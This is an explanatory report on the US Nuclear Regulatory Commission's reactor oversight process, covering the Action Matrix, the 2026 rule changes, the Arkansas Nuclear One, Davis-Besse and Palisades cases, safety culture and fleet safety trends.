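| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | Executive director for operations; the commissioners also meet the licensee | Passes the 95003 inspection and completes the improvements agreed with the NRC |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Set under Chapter 0350, with a safety culture assessment based on 95003 | Executive director and commissioners | Shuts down by order and restarts only with the NRC's permission |

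Colors alone determine a plant's placement in the first four columns. Placement in Column 5 depends on judgment, and the manual gives only examples of what might justify it, such as repeated serious violations or managers who keep failing to fix known problems. The NRC generally expects a plant to go through Column 4 and a 95003 inspection first, but does not require it.

### Passing a supplemental inspection

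Procedure 95001 mostly checks the licensee's own work. If the loose diesel coupling from the last section is rated White, the licensee has to work out why the maintenance procedure didn't specify how tight the bolts should be, and correct the problem. An inspector then judges whether the explanation is right and whether the correction will last.

In Column 3, inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends. They might look for the same omission in the maintenance procedures for other pumps and engines. The licensee has to consider whether its safety culture contributed, and if it misses a weakness that the inspectors find, the NRC can ask for an independent assessment. In Column 4, Procedure 95003 covers much more of the plant. The NRC expects the licensee to have outsiders assess its safety culture and to meet the commissioners, normally within six months. Inspectors can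 start some of the work before the licensee has finished its own analysis, so that managers learn early whether the plant should keep running.

A plant must pass an inspection to move to a better column, even if its performance indicators have already improved. Suppose a plant's scram indicator turns White in spring and returns to Green in summer because an old scram has dropped out of the four-quarter count. The NRC opens a White "parallel finding", and the plant stays in Column 2 until it passes the inspection. If the licensee's analysis is poor, the finding stays open and the inspectors come back.

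The rules on dates can have odd results. A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors formally presented the problem, even if the NRC takes months to decide on the color. In an example from the manual, a plant with one Yellow finding passes its 95002 inspection halfway through the first quarter. In March, inspectors present another problem, and the NRC rates it Yellow near the end of the second quarter. Because the new finding counts from January 1, the two Yellows overlap by about six weeks, and the plant goes to Column 4 although it has already resolved one of them. But the rule also stops a licensee from escaping Column 4 by prolonging the dispute over a color.

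To leave Column 4, a licensee also has to satisfy a confirmatory action letter, in which the NRC records the improvements the licensee has promised. This letter is the only regulatory action the manual requires in Column 4. NRC managers must consider stronger measures, such as an order to shut down, but do not have to use them. For up to two years after the plant leaves the column, the NRC can keep senior managers involved and carry out up to 200 hours of extra inspection.

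### Chapter 0350: plants that have shut down

The Action Matrix is designed for operating reactors. When a plant is shut down, most performance indicators provide little information about it, and the main decision is whether to let it restart. The NRC can therefore move a troubled, shut-down plant to a separate process under Inspection Manual Chapter 0350.

A plant moves from the ordinary matrix to the separate oversight process only under four conditions. The plant must be in Column 4 or 5 or have had a significant event, and it must have shut down or committed to do so. A regulatory hold, such as an order, must be in effect, and NRC managers must decide that the process is worth using. A licensee that shuts down voluntarily to fix its problems may therefore stay under the ordinary matrix.

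A panel of NRC officials takes over from the quarterly reviews, draws up a restart checklist and holds public meetings. When the licensee has met the conditions, the head of the regional office authorizes restart in a letter. If the NRC had issued an order, the executive director or the commissioners may also have to approve the restart. The panel then decides when the plant can return to the ordinary process. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska came under such a panel in December 2011, after flooding and a fire that year, and did not restart until December 2013.

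The NRC can move a plant to Chapter 0350 without considering its performance unacceptable. The agency reviews every quarter whether the plant's performance is unacceptable, and a plant can go through the whole Chapter 0350 process without entering Column 5.

### Departing from the matrix

In rare cases, NRC managers can do more or less than the matrix prescribes. The manual's example is a type of finding that the significance determination process did not anticipate and that would lead to the wrong amount of attention. Such a departure changes the NRC's response but not the plant's column, so managers cannot use it to make a plant's rating look better or worse.

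The regional office must request a departure from the Action Matrix in a memo that explains why the normal response does not fit. The head of the NRC's reactor office must agree, and the executive director must approve it and inform the commissioners. The NRC publishes the memo after notifying the licensee. Staff must also consider whether the case shows that the rules need changing.

In the mid-2000s, for example, the NRC used a departure from the matrix to give extra attention to Indian Point in New York, where radioactive water was leaking into the ground and the emergency sirens were unreliable. Many smaller adjustments do not count as departures. Inspectors can widen a supplemental inspection if the licensee is not meeting its responsibilities, and managers can choose among the actions that a column allows.

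### Three Whites under the old and new rules

A hypothetical plant has three problems in the mitigating systems cornerstone. In the first quarter, the NRC issues a White finding for the diesel coupling. In the second, it issues another because workers left a valve closed in a backup cooling system. In the third, the performance index for a different pumping system turns White for unrelated reasons. The licensee did not identify any of these problems and has not yet passed a supplemental inspection for any of them.

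The previous edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, dated October 25, 2024, treated three Whites in one cornerstone like one Yellow.

| Stage | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First White | Column 2, 95001 | Column 2, 95001 |
| Second White | Column 2, 95001 | Column 2, 95001 |
| Third White | Column 3, 95002 | Column 2, 95001 |
| All three still open after more than five quarters, plus a fourth White in any cornerstone | Column 4, 95003 | Column 2, 95001 |

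The third White used to trigger involvement by the head of the regional office, a public meeting about the licensee's corrections, and the inspectors' own assessment of how far the problems extended. Now the plant can stay in Column 2 with any number of Whites. The licensee is still supposed to look for a common cause when several Whites are in the same cornerstone, but the inspectors mainly review its answer.

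The commissioners' January 2026 instructions describe only the change that stops multiple Whites from moving a plant to Column 3. The May edition also removes the rules under which Whites could help put a plant in Column 4. Under the old rules, a plant went to Column 4 if it had a Yellow and a White open together for more than five quarters, or three Whites in each of two cornerstones. Now the first plant stays in Column 3 and the second in Column 2. Column 4's name still includes "repetitive", and the manual still has an instruction for plants that reach "repetitive" status, but it no longer defines that status.

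Whether three Whites are as serious as one Yellow depends on the Whites. The coupling finding added 4.9 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. Three findings of that size would add

3 × 4.9 in a million = 14.7 in a million,

which would be Yellow if it were a single finding. Three that each added 2 in a million would total only 6 in a million, well within White. Addition is a rough guide in any case. The three faults may not have existed at the same time, and if they did, they could be more dangerous together than the sum suggests, because each system is supposed to be there when another fails.

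Two Whites in a cornerstone were originally enough to put a plant in Column 3, but according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), nobody had documented a technical reason for choosing two. NRC staff then compared the colors using risk models and past inspection reports, and concluded that three Whites were closer than two to one Yellow and did indicate degraded performance. The NRC raised the threshold to three in 2016.

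Until 2023, the NRC kept each finding open for at least four quarters, partly so that several could add up and reveal a wider problem. That year it decided to close a finding as soon as the licensee passes the inspection, which rewards quick repairs but leaves less time for findings to overlap. In the same decision, it made the rule for indicators stricter by keeping them as inputs after they return to Green. The 2026 change removed a safeguard that the NRC had already weakened twice.

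### Credit for finding your own White

The commissioners also approved a credit for licensees that identify a White problem themselves. The finding remains White, but it no longer moves the plant out of Column 1. The licensee has to analyze the cause, and inspectors review the analysis as one of their yearly samples of the corrective action program. The NRC budgets time for only seven to nine of these samples a year, so inspectors who review a White finding may review one fewer problem of another kind.

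The diesel coupling would probably not qualify. The engine stopped during a test, and under the manual a problem found through a failure does not count as licensee-identified, at least in the rules on old design faults. If a mechanic had noticed the missing instruction, checked the bolts and reported the coupling before the engine failed, the licensee would have a much better claim. Because the credit depends on this distinction, the commissioners told the staff to define it clearly. The May edition uses the term "licensee-identified White findings" throughout but does not include it in the list of definitions.

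The case for the credit is that a licensee should not be worse off for looking for problems. A search takes staff time even if it finds nothing, and under the old rules, finding a problem could bring extra inspection and a public drop in the plant's rating. But a fault that nobody looks for can remain until the equipment is needed. One commissioner argued in a vote sheet published by the NRC that the credit would encourage licensees to find problems early and resolve them promptly.

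The NRC already had a similar but narrower incentive for old design faults. If a licensee finds one through a voluntary review, corrects it, and meets two other conditions, the NRC does not combine the finding with others in the matrix. A Yellow or Red finding still leads to a 95002 inspection. The new credit applies only to White findings, but it also covers recent failures and replaces the supplemental inspection with a sample.

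The main drawback is that Column 1 becomes less informative. The matrix describes plants in that column as fully meeting their cornerstone objectives, and they can now include a plant with several White findings. A reader would have to check the findings to distinguish it from a plant with none. The agency has also softened its terms. The 2024 edition called White "low-to-moderate" significance and Yellow "substantial", while the 2026 edition calls them "low" and "moderate".

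The credit also makes the line between White and Yellow more important. If a licensee identifies a problem that adds 9 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, the plant stays in Column 1, but at 11 in a million it goes directly to Column 3. The licensee therefore has more reason than before to contest the estimate.

### How the commissioners divided

SECY-25-0045, a June 2025 staff paper, proposed both changes along with the abandoned review of performance indicators. Crowell and Marzano supported the credit but not ending aggregation, the NRC's term for adding up Whites.

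*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* pointed out that no plant had had enough Whites to reach Column 3 since 2015. Crowell thought this might mean that the program was working as intended and that the rule did not need to change. Although the same record could suggest that the rule was useless, a rule that never applies puts little burden on the industry, so removing it would bring little relief and would take away a safeguard the NRC would need if performance got worse. The record is also less impressive than it sounds, because the NRC raised the threshold from two Whites to three just after 2015.

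In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano liked matching the response more closely to safety significance but considered the decision premature. He thought that fewer Whites would count with the credit in place, so three that did might be a reliable sign of real decline. He also expected the staff to propose changes to how inspectors screen findings, and wanted to consider the combined effect. The staff sent the commissioners that proposal, along with the cuts in baseline inspection, on February 6, 2026, eleven days after the commissioners' decision.

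Wright approved both changes, according to the NRC's published vote sheet. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) does not list the votes by proposal, but two of the five commissioners were unwilling to end aggregation, so Nieh and Weaver must have joined Wright to make a majority.

The commissioners also gave up a routine check on the matrix. NRC managers used to brief them in public every year on how the agency was handling its most troubled plants. A separate meeting will now take place only if a plant meets set criteria for serious problems. The change saves time in years when there is no such plant to discuss, and Crowell and Marzano both supported it.

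### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

On March 31, 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant near Russellville, were moving the stator of Unit 1's generator. The stator, the part that stays still while the rotor turns inside it, weighed more than 500 tons. Their temporary hoist collapsed, killing one worker and injuring eight others.

Unit 1, already shut down for refueling, lost its outside power, and its diesel generators had to power the cooling systems. Unit 2 was at full power and shut down automatically. The falling stator had also broken a fire-water pipe, and the water later caused an electrical fault that cut off part of Unit 2's outside power. Entergy, the licensee, had let a contractor use the hoist without an adequate review of its design or a proper load test.

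The NRC sent a special inspection team soon afterward, under separate rules for serious events. Applying the matrix took much longer because the NRC first had to assign each finding a color. In March 2014 the agency proposed Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2. Entergy argued its case at a conference. On June 23, 2014, almost 15 months after the accident, the NRC made both findings Yellow, which put both units in Column 3.

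A final Red finding would have put Unit 1 in Column 4 at once. Instead, the plant got there because of problems with its flood barriers. The accident had led to a closer look at the barriers, and Entergy and the NRC found more than 100 deficiencies, such as unsealed openings. In January 2015 the NRC issued another Yellow finding to each unit, and in March it moved both to Column 4.

Entergy spent most of that year analyzing what had gone wrong. It told investors that preparing for the NRC's inspection had cost roughly $50 million in 2015. A large team carried out the 95003 inspection at the site over several weeks in early 2016, and in June the NRC issued its report and a confirmatory action letter. Inspectors then returned about every three months for two years to check whether Entergy had done what it promised and whether the changes were working. In June 2018 the NRC closed the letter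 and moved both units directly to Column 1, more than five years after the accident and over three years after they entered Column 4.

The 2026 rules would have put the plant in Column 4 too, since it had two Yellows per unit. The new rules matter more for a plant whose individual problems are smaller.

### A fixed response or a free hand

Before 2000, senior managers both judged a plant's performance and chose the response at their twice-yearly meetings. Now regional staff apply the matrix as results arrive, and senior managers mostly check that the response was appropriate. Entergy knew in January 2015 that a second Yellow meant Column 4 and roughly what inspection would follow. A utility on the old Watch List had no such guide and usually faced a long shutdown. Both Arkansas reactors could keep operating while Entergy worked through its list of improvements.

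A fixed response also makes it easier for officials to act. The head of a regional office does not have to persuade colleagues that a plant deserves a large inspection, and a utility has less to gain from lobbying. If the NRC fails to send an inspection team, anyone can see the omission by checking the table. The fixed response directly addresses GAO's old complaint that the agency let known problems persist.

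The Action Matrix moves much of the argument to an earlier stage. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the choice between Red and Yellow for Unit 1 depended on contested estimates and delayed Column 4 by about nine months. The NRC had known since the first day that a worker had died and that both reactors had lost some or all of their outside power. Officials with discretion could have started the broader inspection on those facts alone. The risk of giving them that discretion is that they could also have decided the inspection was unnecessary.

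The matrix also handles patterns badly. A manager who sees a plant receive five Whites in a year would probably suspect a common cause, however the risk model rated each one. Aggregation was a crude way to build that suspicion into the rules. Without it, the NRC can respond more strongly only at its discretion, through a formal departure or a wider inspection, and the manager has to explain why five Whites need more than the matrix prescribes.

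The benefits of a fixed response also depend on how easily the agency can change the table. Until now, significant revisions have needed the commissioners' approval, which is why Crowell's and Marzano's objections are on the public record. In January 2026 the commissioners told the staff to end this requirement once they had ruled on the wider revision of the program. The staff will then only have to inform the commissioners of such revisions.

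## Safety culture and workers' freedom to raise concerns

A plant's findings may share a cause, such as rushed work or mechanics who no longer report faults because nobody fixes them. The NRC tags many findings with one of three cross-cutting areas to help it notice such patterns.

Human performance covers how people plan, supervise and do their work, including the training and procedures they are given. Problem identification and resolution covers whether the licensee notices, understands and fixes its problems, mostly through the corrective action program. In a safety-conscious work environment, employees feel free to raise safety concerns, and managers deal with each concern promptly and tell the person who raised it what they did.

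The loose diesel coupling could belong to any of the three areas, depending on its cause. If whoever wrote the maintenance procedure forgot to say how tight the bolts should be, the area is human performance. If a mechanic reported the omission and nobody corrected it, the area is problem identification and resolution. If the mechanic noticed it but was afraid to tell his supervisor, the area is the work environment.

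Two years after the ROP began, such weaknesses became dangerous at a plant in Ohio before they showed up in its indicators and findings. The ROP's designers had expected them to show up there first.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor head

The water that cools most American reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. If the water leaks onto ordinary steel, the acid can corrode it. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the head, or lid, of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

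FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor in spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and let the reactor run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had largely wanted to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole beside it about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through its lid. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage over the previous year by about 6 in 1,000, 60 times the threshold for a Red finding.

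Until then, Davis-Besse's indicators had been Green and the plant had been in the first column of the Action Matrix. The leakage indicator gave no warning because the leak was far below the license limit.

The plant's records contained better evidence. Workers had seen boric acid on the head by 1996, and in 2000 they photographed rust-colored deposits running down from it. From 1999, fine rust kept clogging radiation monitor filters, and crews repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. For years, managers put off cutting larger openings that would have made the head easier to clean and inspect. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production combined with a habit of doing the minimum that regulations required.

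NRC inspectors knew about the filters and coolers but did not connect them with the head, which was under insulation and out of reach while the reactor ran. GAO reported in 2004 that the inspectors had not been trained to recognize how dangerous boric acid corrosion could be. The regional office was also busy with plants it considered worse, and for part of the late 1990s it had only one resident inspector at the site. FirstEnergy also misled the agency in 2001 about how thoroughly it had inspected the head. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had made false statements and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

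The plant stayed shut for two years under the Chapter 0350 process, and FirstEnergy had to improve its safety culture before restarting in March 2004. The commissioners then told the staff to address safety culture more fully in the ROP. From July 2006, inspectors tied their findings more closely to elements of safety culture, and supplemental inspections examined whether culture had contributed to a plant's problems.

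The NRC's task force on Davis-Besse also influenced the yearly assessments. Under the NRC's manual, officials must still check their own view of each plant against the conclusions of outside reviewers such as INPO. They do not mention INPO's conclusions in the published letters.

### From tags to themes

Until 2026, inspectors also chose a more specific label within each area, called an aspect, of which there were 23 in all. For the coupling, an inspector could have chosen "documentation", because the procedure was incomplete, or "resources", because that aspect included giving workers adequate procedures. The choice mattered because six findings with the same aspect in a year made a "cross-cutting theme".

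According to *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025), NRC reviews in 2014 and 2020 found that parts of the program duplicated each other. They also found that applying the program was inherently subjective, so staff often spent a lot of effort on issues of little safety significance. In January 2026 the commissioners abolished the aspects as labels for findings but kept the three areas.

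| Area | What makes a theme | When the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 findings in 12 months | Third assessment in a row with the theme |
| Problem identification and resolution | 12 findings in 12 months | Third in a row |
| Safety-conscious work environment | Within 18 months, one finding that affected more than one person, a chilling effect letter, or serious enforcement over discrimination | Normally the fourth in a row |

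The NRC makes these assessments twice a year, so a theme in the first two areas takes at least a year to become a cross-cutting issue. Even then, the plant stays in the same column of the Action Matrix. The NRC follows up through inspections and can ask the licensee for a written response, a meeting or an independent assessment of its safety culture. If the issue persists, senior officials may meet the company's board of directors.

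Dropping the aspects should end many arguments about labels, but it also discards information. Six findings about poor procedures, once enough to make a theme, now count as six of the 20 needed, alongside unrelated findings about training or supervision.

The thresholds also look very high. Even the problem-identification procedure, which produced the most findings, yielded fewer than two per site per year. The May 2026 screening test will reduce findings further, so a plant could have a serious pattern of weak work without coming near 20 findings. The commissioners told the staff to re-evaluate the thresholds or propose another objective way to assign themes.

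Under guidance added in 2024, NRC managers should consider warning a licensee about its safety culture, even before there is a theme, if findings in one area rise for more than one quarter or if the resident inspectors are worried.

### Allegations and chilling effect letters

If workers are afraid to raise concerns, the findings may not show it. Workers can go to their supervisor, file a report in the corrective action program, or use the licensee's employee concerns program, which handles complaints outside the normal chain of command. They can also go directly to the NRC through a resident inspector or its hotline.

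The NRC calls a claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy an allegation until someone establishes whether it is true. A panel of officials decides whether to send inspectors, open an investigation, or ask the licensee to look into it and report back. The agency tries to protect the worker's identity, though in a small team managers may be able to guess who complained.

Federal rules forbid licensees to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, and the NRC can fine a company that does. A worker who wants to get their job back or recover lost pay must file a complaint with the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days.

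The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" when a group of employees is reluctant to report safety or regulatory concerns. This is harder to deal with because it is not in itself a violation. It can happen even if nobody can prove that a manager punished anyone, since workers may react to a rumor or to a colleague's unexplained dismissal.

In 2014, 29 security officers at the Palisades plant in Michigan, then owned by Entergy, told the NRC that they feared retaliation from their supervisors if they raised safety concerns, according to the public radio network Michigan Public (2014). An NRC spokeswoman said that the agency could not take enforcement action over a poor safety culture. Some officers believed that two supervisors had lost their jobs for speaking up, but a plant official told Michigan Public that the company was not dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The NRC investigated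 another former officer's claim of retaliation and did not uphold it, according to Michigan Public's *Regulators find former Palisades employee did not face discrimination after raising concerns* (2015). That finding settled only her case, and the other officers may still have feared retaliation.

When the NRC concludes that a group of workers is afraid to raise concerns, it can send the licensee a chilling effect letter. In this public letter, the NRC describes the problem and asks how the company will address it.

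Allegation counts can help identify which sites to look at more closely. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources. Palisades had one in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026, the most of any operating site that year.

These counts are hard to interpret. More workers usually means more allegations. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had 29 in 2022, when one was about to start up and the other was still being built, but only four in 2025. A rise may also mean that workers trust the NRC, or that they have given up on their own managers. A low count is no more reassuring, because workers might be too frightened to report anything.

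### The 2026 letter to Palisades

Entergy closed Palisades in 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. Holtec is now trying to make Palisades the first American nuclear plant to restart after entering decommissioning. Holtec had never operated a nuclear plant before, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*.

In February 2026, sensors detected elevated airborne radiation in a work area at Palisades. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* reports that staff took some precautions but repeatedly failed to alert the radiation protection manager or file the required reports. They also dismissed high readings from monitors on workers' clothing as contamination without properly checking. Holtec said it had found the root cause and strengthened its procedures, oversight and staffing,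 and that no worker had come near the federal dose limit.

The NRC rated both violations Green. Its August 31 inspection report, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), gave Holtec 30 days to contest the violations or any cross-cutting area it assigned.

By then another NRC team had visited the plant, after routine inspections and "other avenues" raised doubts about whether workers felt free to speak up. From July 20 to September 3, three inspectors, one of them the manager of the NRC's safety culture program, interviewed staff, watched them work and read records. They found no violations, and most workers were willing to raise safety concerns. But they concluded that two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, had a chilled work environment.

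The NRC told Holtec so on October 13 in a letter, also titled *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026). It said that the corrective action and employee concerns programs had contained warnings that managers could have used, and that what the managers had done so far had not worked. It asked Holtec to inform the workforce and have an experienced independent organization evaluate the problem. Within 30 days, the company was to send a plan explaining:

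- how it would provide reassurance while the evaluation was under way;
- how the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned;
- how it would check for the same problem elsewhere at the plant;
- what it would correct, and how it would measure the results;
- how it would address the effectiveness of its corrective action and employee concerns programs.

The NRC said the problem would not harm the restart, because supervisors and independent checks of the work would still protect safety. This is only partly convincing. Quality assurance is one of a plant's independent checks, and the supply chain department helps keep unsuitable parts out of safety equipment. Other people may catch what these departments miss, but they will have less help from colleagues whose job is to look for faults.

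Critics saw the letter as another sign that the plant was not ready. On August 30 a fuel assembly had tipped over during loading, and Holtec did not recover it until October. In The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026), Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the group Don't Waste Michigan, claimed that more than half the staff in the two departments expected to be fired for raising concerns. His claim is much stronger than the cover letter's.

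Holtec accepted the NRC's conclusion. Its chief nuclear officer, Fadi Diya, acknowledged that employees might stay silent because of "a perceived fear of retaliation", according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). The company had already held town hall meetings, put up posters and sent messages from senior staff. It also set up an assessment team to interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February. Site managers are not allowed to choose whom the team interviews, sit in on confidential interviews or change the team's findings.

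These rules matter more than the posters, since an employee who is afraid to speak up already knows that company policy encourages it. But Holtec promises only that evaluators will be independent of the affected departments and of the decisions under review. Under the NRC's manual, employees from elsewhere in the company can carry out an independent assessment, but only outsiders can carry out a third-party one. Workers who fear Holtec's managers might say more to an outsider.

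The letter may have little effect on the plant's formal assessment before mid-2028. If the usual timetable applies to Palisades, the letter creates a theme in the assessments for 2026, for the year to June 2027, and for 2027. The fourth assessment would come in mid-2028 and could turn the theme into a cross-cutting issue. By then the letter would be more than 18 months old and would count only if it was still open.

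### Whether the NRC can judge a culture

Nieh warned his fellow commissioners against asking the staff for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. He argued that the agency has few experts in behavioral science and does not need such a method unless there are signs of trouble. He relied on resident inspectors, supplemental inspections, the NRC's policy statement on safety culture and the industry's own organizations.

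Davis-Besse is a strong counterexample. It had resident inspectors and INPO evaluated it, but its colors were Green, so it had no supplemental inspection that could have revealed a weak culture. The NRC has since strengthened its inspections, and its current procedure for problem identification requires inspectors to confirm that a plant has a safety-conscious work environment. But inspectors can still miss signs of trouble they are not trained to recognize.

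Nieh is right that a score would be hard to defend. Suppose a plant has 600 workers, 30 of them in two departments like those at Palisades. If 20 of the 30 are afraid to speak and everyone else is comfortable, a site-wide survey would show that almost 97 percent feel free to raise concerns, even if everyone answered honestly. Some of the 20 might not, which would make the result look even better. And if a bad score cost the company money, its managers would have a reason to coach the staff before the survey.

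Closer study can reduce these problems. In the large inspection for Column 4 plants, the NRC has two safety culture assessors observe selected work in each area using a structured method. The team also reads the plant's own investigations and up to five years of earlier culture assessments. Agreement between the assessors' observations and the records is better evidence than a survey, but an inspection like this takes too many specialists to do routinely at every plant.

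The NRC's response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. Retaliation and falsifying records are specific acts that investigators can prove, so they can justify fines. Interviews that agree with one another are enough to require an outside evaluation, because a mistake would cause the licensee little more than lost staff time and some embarrassment. Moving a plant to a worse column on the same evidence would be harder to justify, and licensees would probably dispute the interviews as they now dispute risk models.

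The NRC still has options between sending a warning letter and issuing a color-coded finding. A source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped to have Palisades running by March 2027, a month after the planned follow-up with workers. The NRC could have asked Holtec to promise, in a confirmatory action letter, not to restart the plant until the follow-up showed that people in the two departments were willing to raise concerns.

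## Whether the process finds decline early

No American power reactor has melted down since the ROP began in 2000, but that would probably be true even if the process had failed. Suppose that the country has 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, like the plant in the diesel examples. The expected number of core damage accidents in 25 years is

100 × 0.00002 × 25 = 0.05.

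If weak oversight had let the risk at every plant rise tenfold, the expected number of accidents would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 61 percent.

A better test is to examine smaller events and their timing. The process works if a plant that is getting worse receives a poor color rating while its problems are still small, and if the extra inspection that follows stops the decline. Fleet-wide statistics can only partly show whether this happens, because the average can improve while one plant gets steadily worse.

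### Fleet trends since 2000

When NRC staff proposed cutting inspection in February 2026, they relied mainly on four measures of performance.

| Measure | What it counts | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | Upsets, such as a loss of outside power, and equipment faults that could have led toward core damage | Number per year, 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
| Scrams | All reactor scrams | Yearly average since 2020 against the ROP's first five years | Down by roughly half |
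| Findings worse than Green | White, Yellow and Red inspection findings | Yearly average since 2015 against 2000–2014 | Down about 70% |
| Indicators worse than Green | White, Yellow and Red performance indicators | Yearly average for 2015–2024 against 2000–2014 | Down 86% |

The NRC's usual cutoff for a precursor is a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. The criteria have stayed much the same since 2000, and disputes over what counts as a scram affect only a few cases, so the first two rows are the best evidence. The staff did note a slight upward trend in scrams toward the end of the period.

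The four measures also overlap. A single bad scram can count as both a scram and a precursor, and can also turn an indicator White. The table therefore contains fewer than four independent confirmations that plants have improved.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, also saw some improvement. Its report *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2013* counted ten "near-misses" that year, incidents that made core damage at least ten times as likely, and found them fewer and less severe than in previous years.

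### Other reasons for the improvement

Apart from the thirteen reactors in the 1999 trial, every plant came under the ROP on the same day, so there is no comparison group of similar plants without it. Scrams had also been falling steeply since the 1980s, when the NRC still used SALP. Research on nuclear regulation often has this kind of problem. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examined whether tougher scrutiny of license applications in the 1970s made plants safer once they were running, and reported that its data and methods could not credibly establish the cause.

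The NRC staff themselves attribute much of the drop in findings worse than Green to changes in the plants. Take the diesel fault that lasted 90 days and added 14.8 in a million to the chance of core damage, which is Yellow. Suppose that the plant has since bought a portable generator that would prevent core damage in 95 percent of the accidents where the fault matters. The increase is now

14.8 in a million × 0.05 = 0.74 in a million,

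which is Green, although the mechanics made exactly the same mistake. Plants have bought much of this portable equipment because of the orders after Fukushima. That part of the improvement came from the NRC's power to add requirements to a license, and the ROP had little to do with it.

Added backup equipment makes decline harder to see. At a plant with more of it, a staff mistake has to be more serious before the NRC rates it White, so a Green rating is now weaker evidence that staff are working well.

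Closures are a weaker explanation. Thirteen reactors have closed since 2000 and four have started up or restarted, but the NRC says calculating the trends per reactor gives essentially the same results. That calculation would not remove the effect of the worst plants closing. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists the average Action Matrix column of 106 reactors between late 2000 and the end of 2023. Fort Calhoun, Kewaunee and Pilgrim, which have all closed, have three of the six worst averages. The thirteen closed reactors average 1.37, compared with 1.22 for the fleet, but leaving them out lowers the fleet's average only to about 1.20.

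Changed thresholds explain part of the fall in findings, as the staff acknowledge for security. They cannot explain why scrams fell.

Ownership also changed when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers after states opened their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety measures at the plants that were sold with changes at other plants. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, including the ROP, provided that safety would have changed in the same way in both groups without the sales. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity.

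Her summary for LSE (2014) suggests a reason. An independent producer loses profit whenever its reactor is shut down, while a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. She also cautioned that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, a catastrophe.

The result may not hold up. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier research and found a much smaller effect on scrams. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. New owners may therefore have contributed little to the trend, though neither study supports the fear that deregulation would make plants less safe.

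### The industry's own inspectors

The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry, and gives it a grade that INPO shares with the company's chief executive. INPO also accredits training programs.

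A bad INPO grade is embarrassing because other chief executives hear about it, and it can also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long outages. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

According to the Cato Institute, when an accident harms the public and the cost exceeds the plant's liability insurance, federal law also divides the excess among all reactor operators, up to a limit. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants, besides the risk that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

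INPO had operated for two decades when the ROP began, so it may have contributed to the earlier fall in scrams as well as the later one. Outsiders cannot estimate how much, because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. If INPO deserves much of the credit, the fleet's record is weaker evidence for the ROP. It might also be safe for the NRC to inspect less in that case, but only as long as INPO stays as demanding as it was when the NRC inspected more.

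### Regional differences in minor findings

A growing number of small lapses, which inspectors record as Green findings, should be an early sign of decline. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) counted these findings together with the least serious violations under traditional enforcement, and found that the totals depended heavily on the plant's location.

| 2000–2012 | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
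|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Minor findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Share of reactors whose company ran several plants | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

NRC officials told GAO that more inspection might explain the regional differences in findings, but the West had more findings than the Northeast with fewer inspection hours per reactor. They also suggested that older reactors might have more problems, but the western reactors were the youngest on average. GAO somewhat overstates the difference in findings per inspection hour. It reports that the West had more than 3.5 times as many as the Southeast, but it got that figure by dividing a second time by the number of reactors. The figures in its table give a ratio of 2.3.

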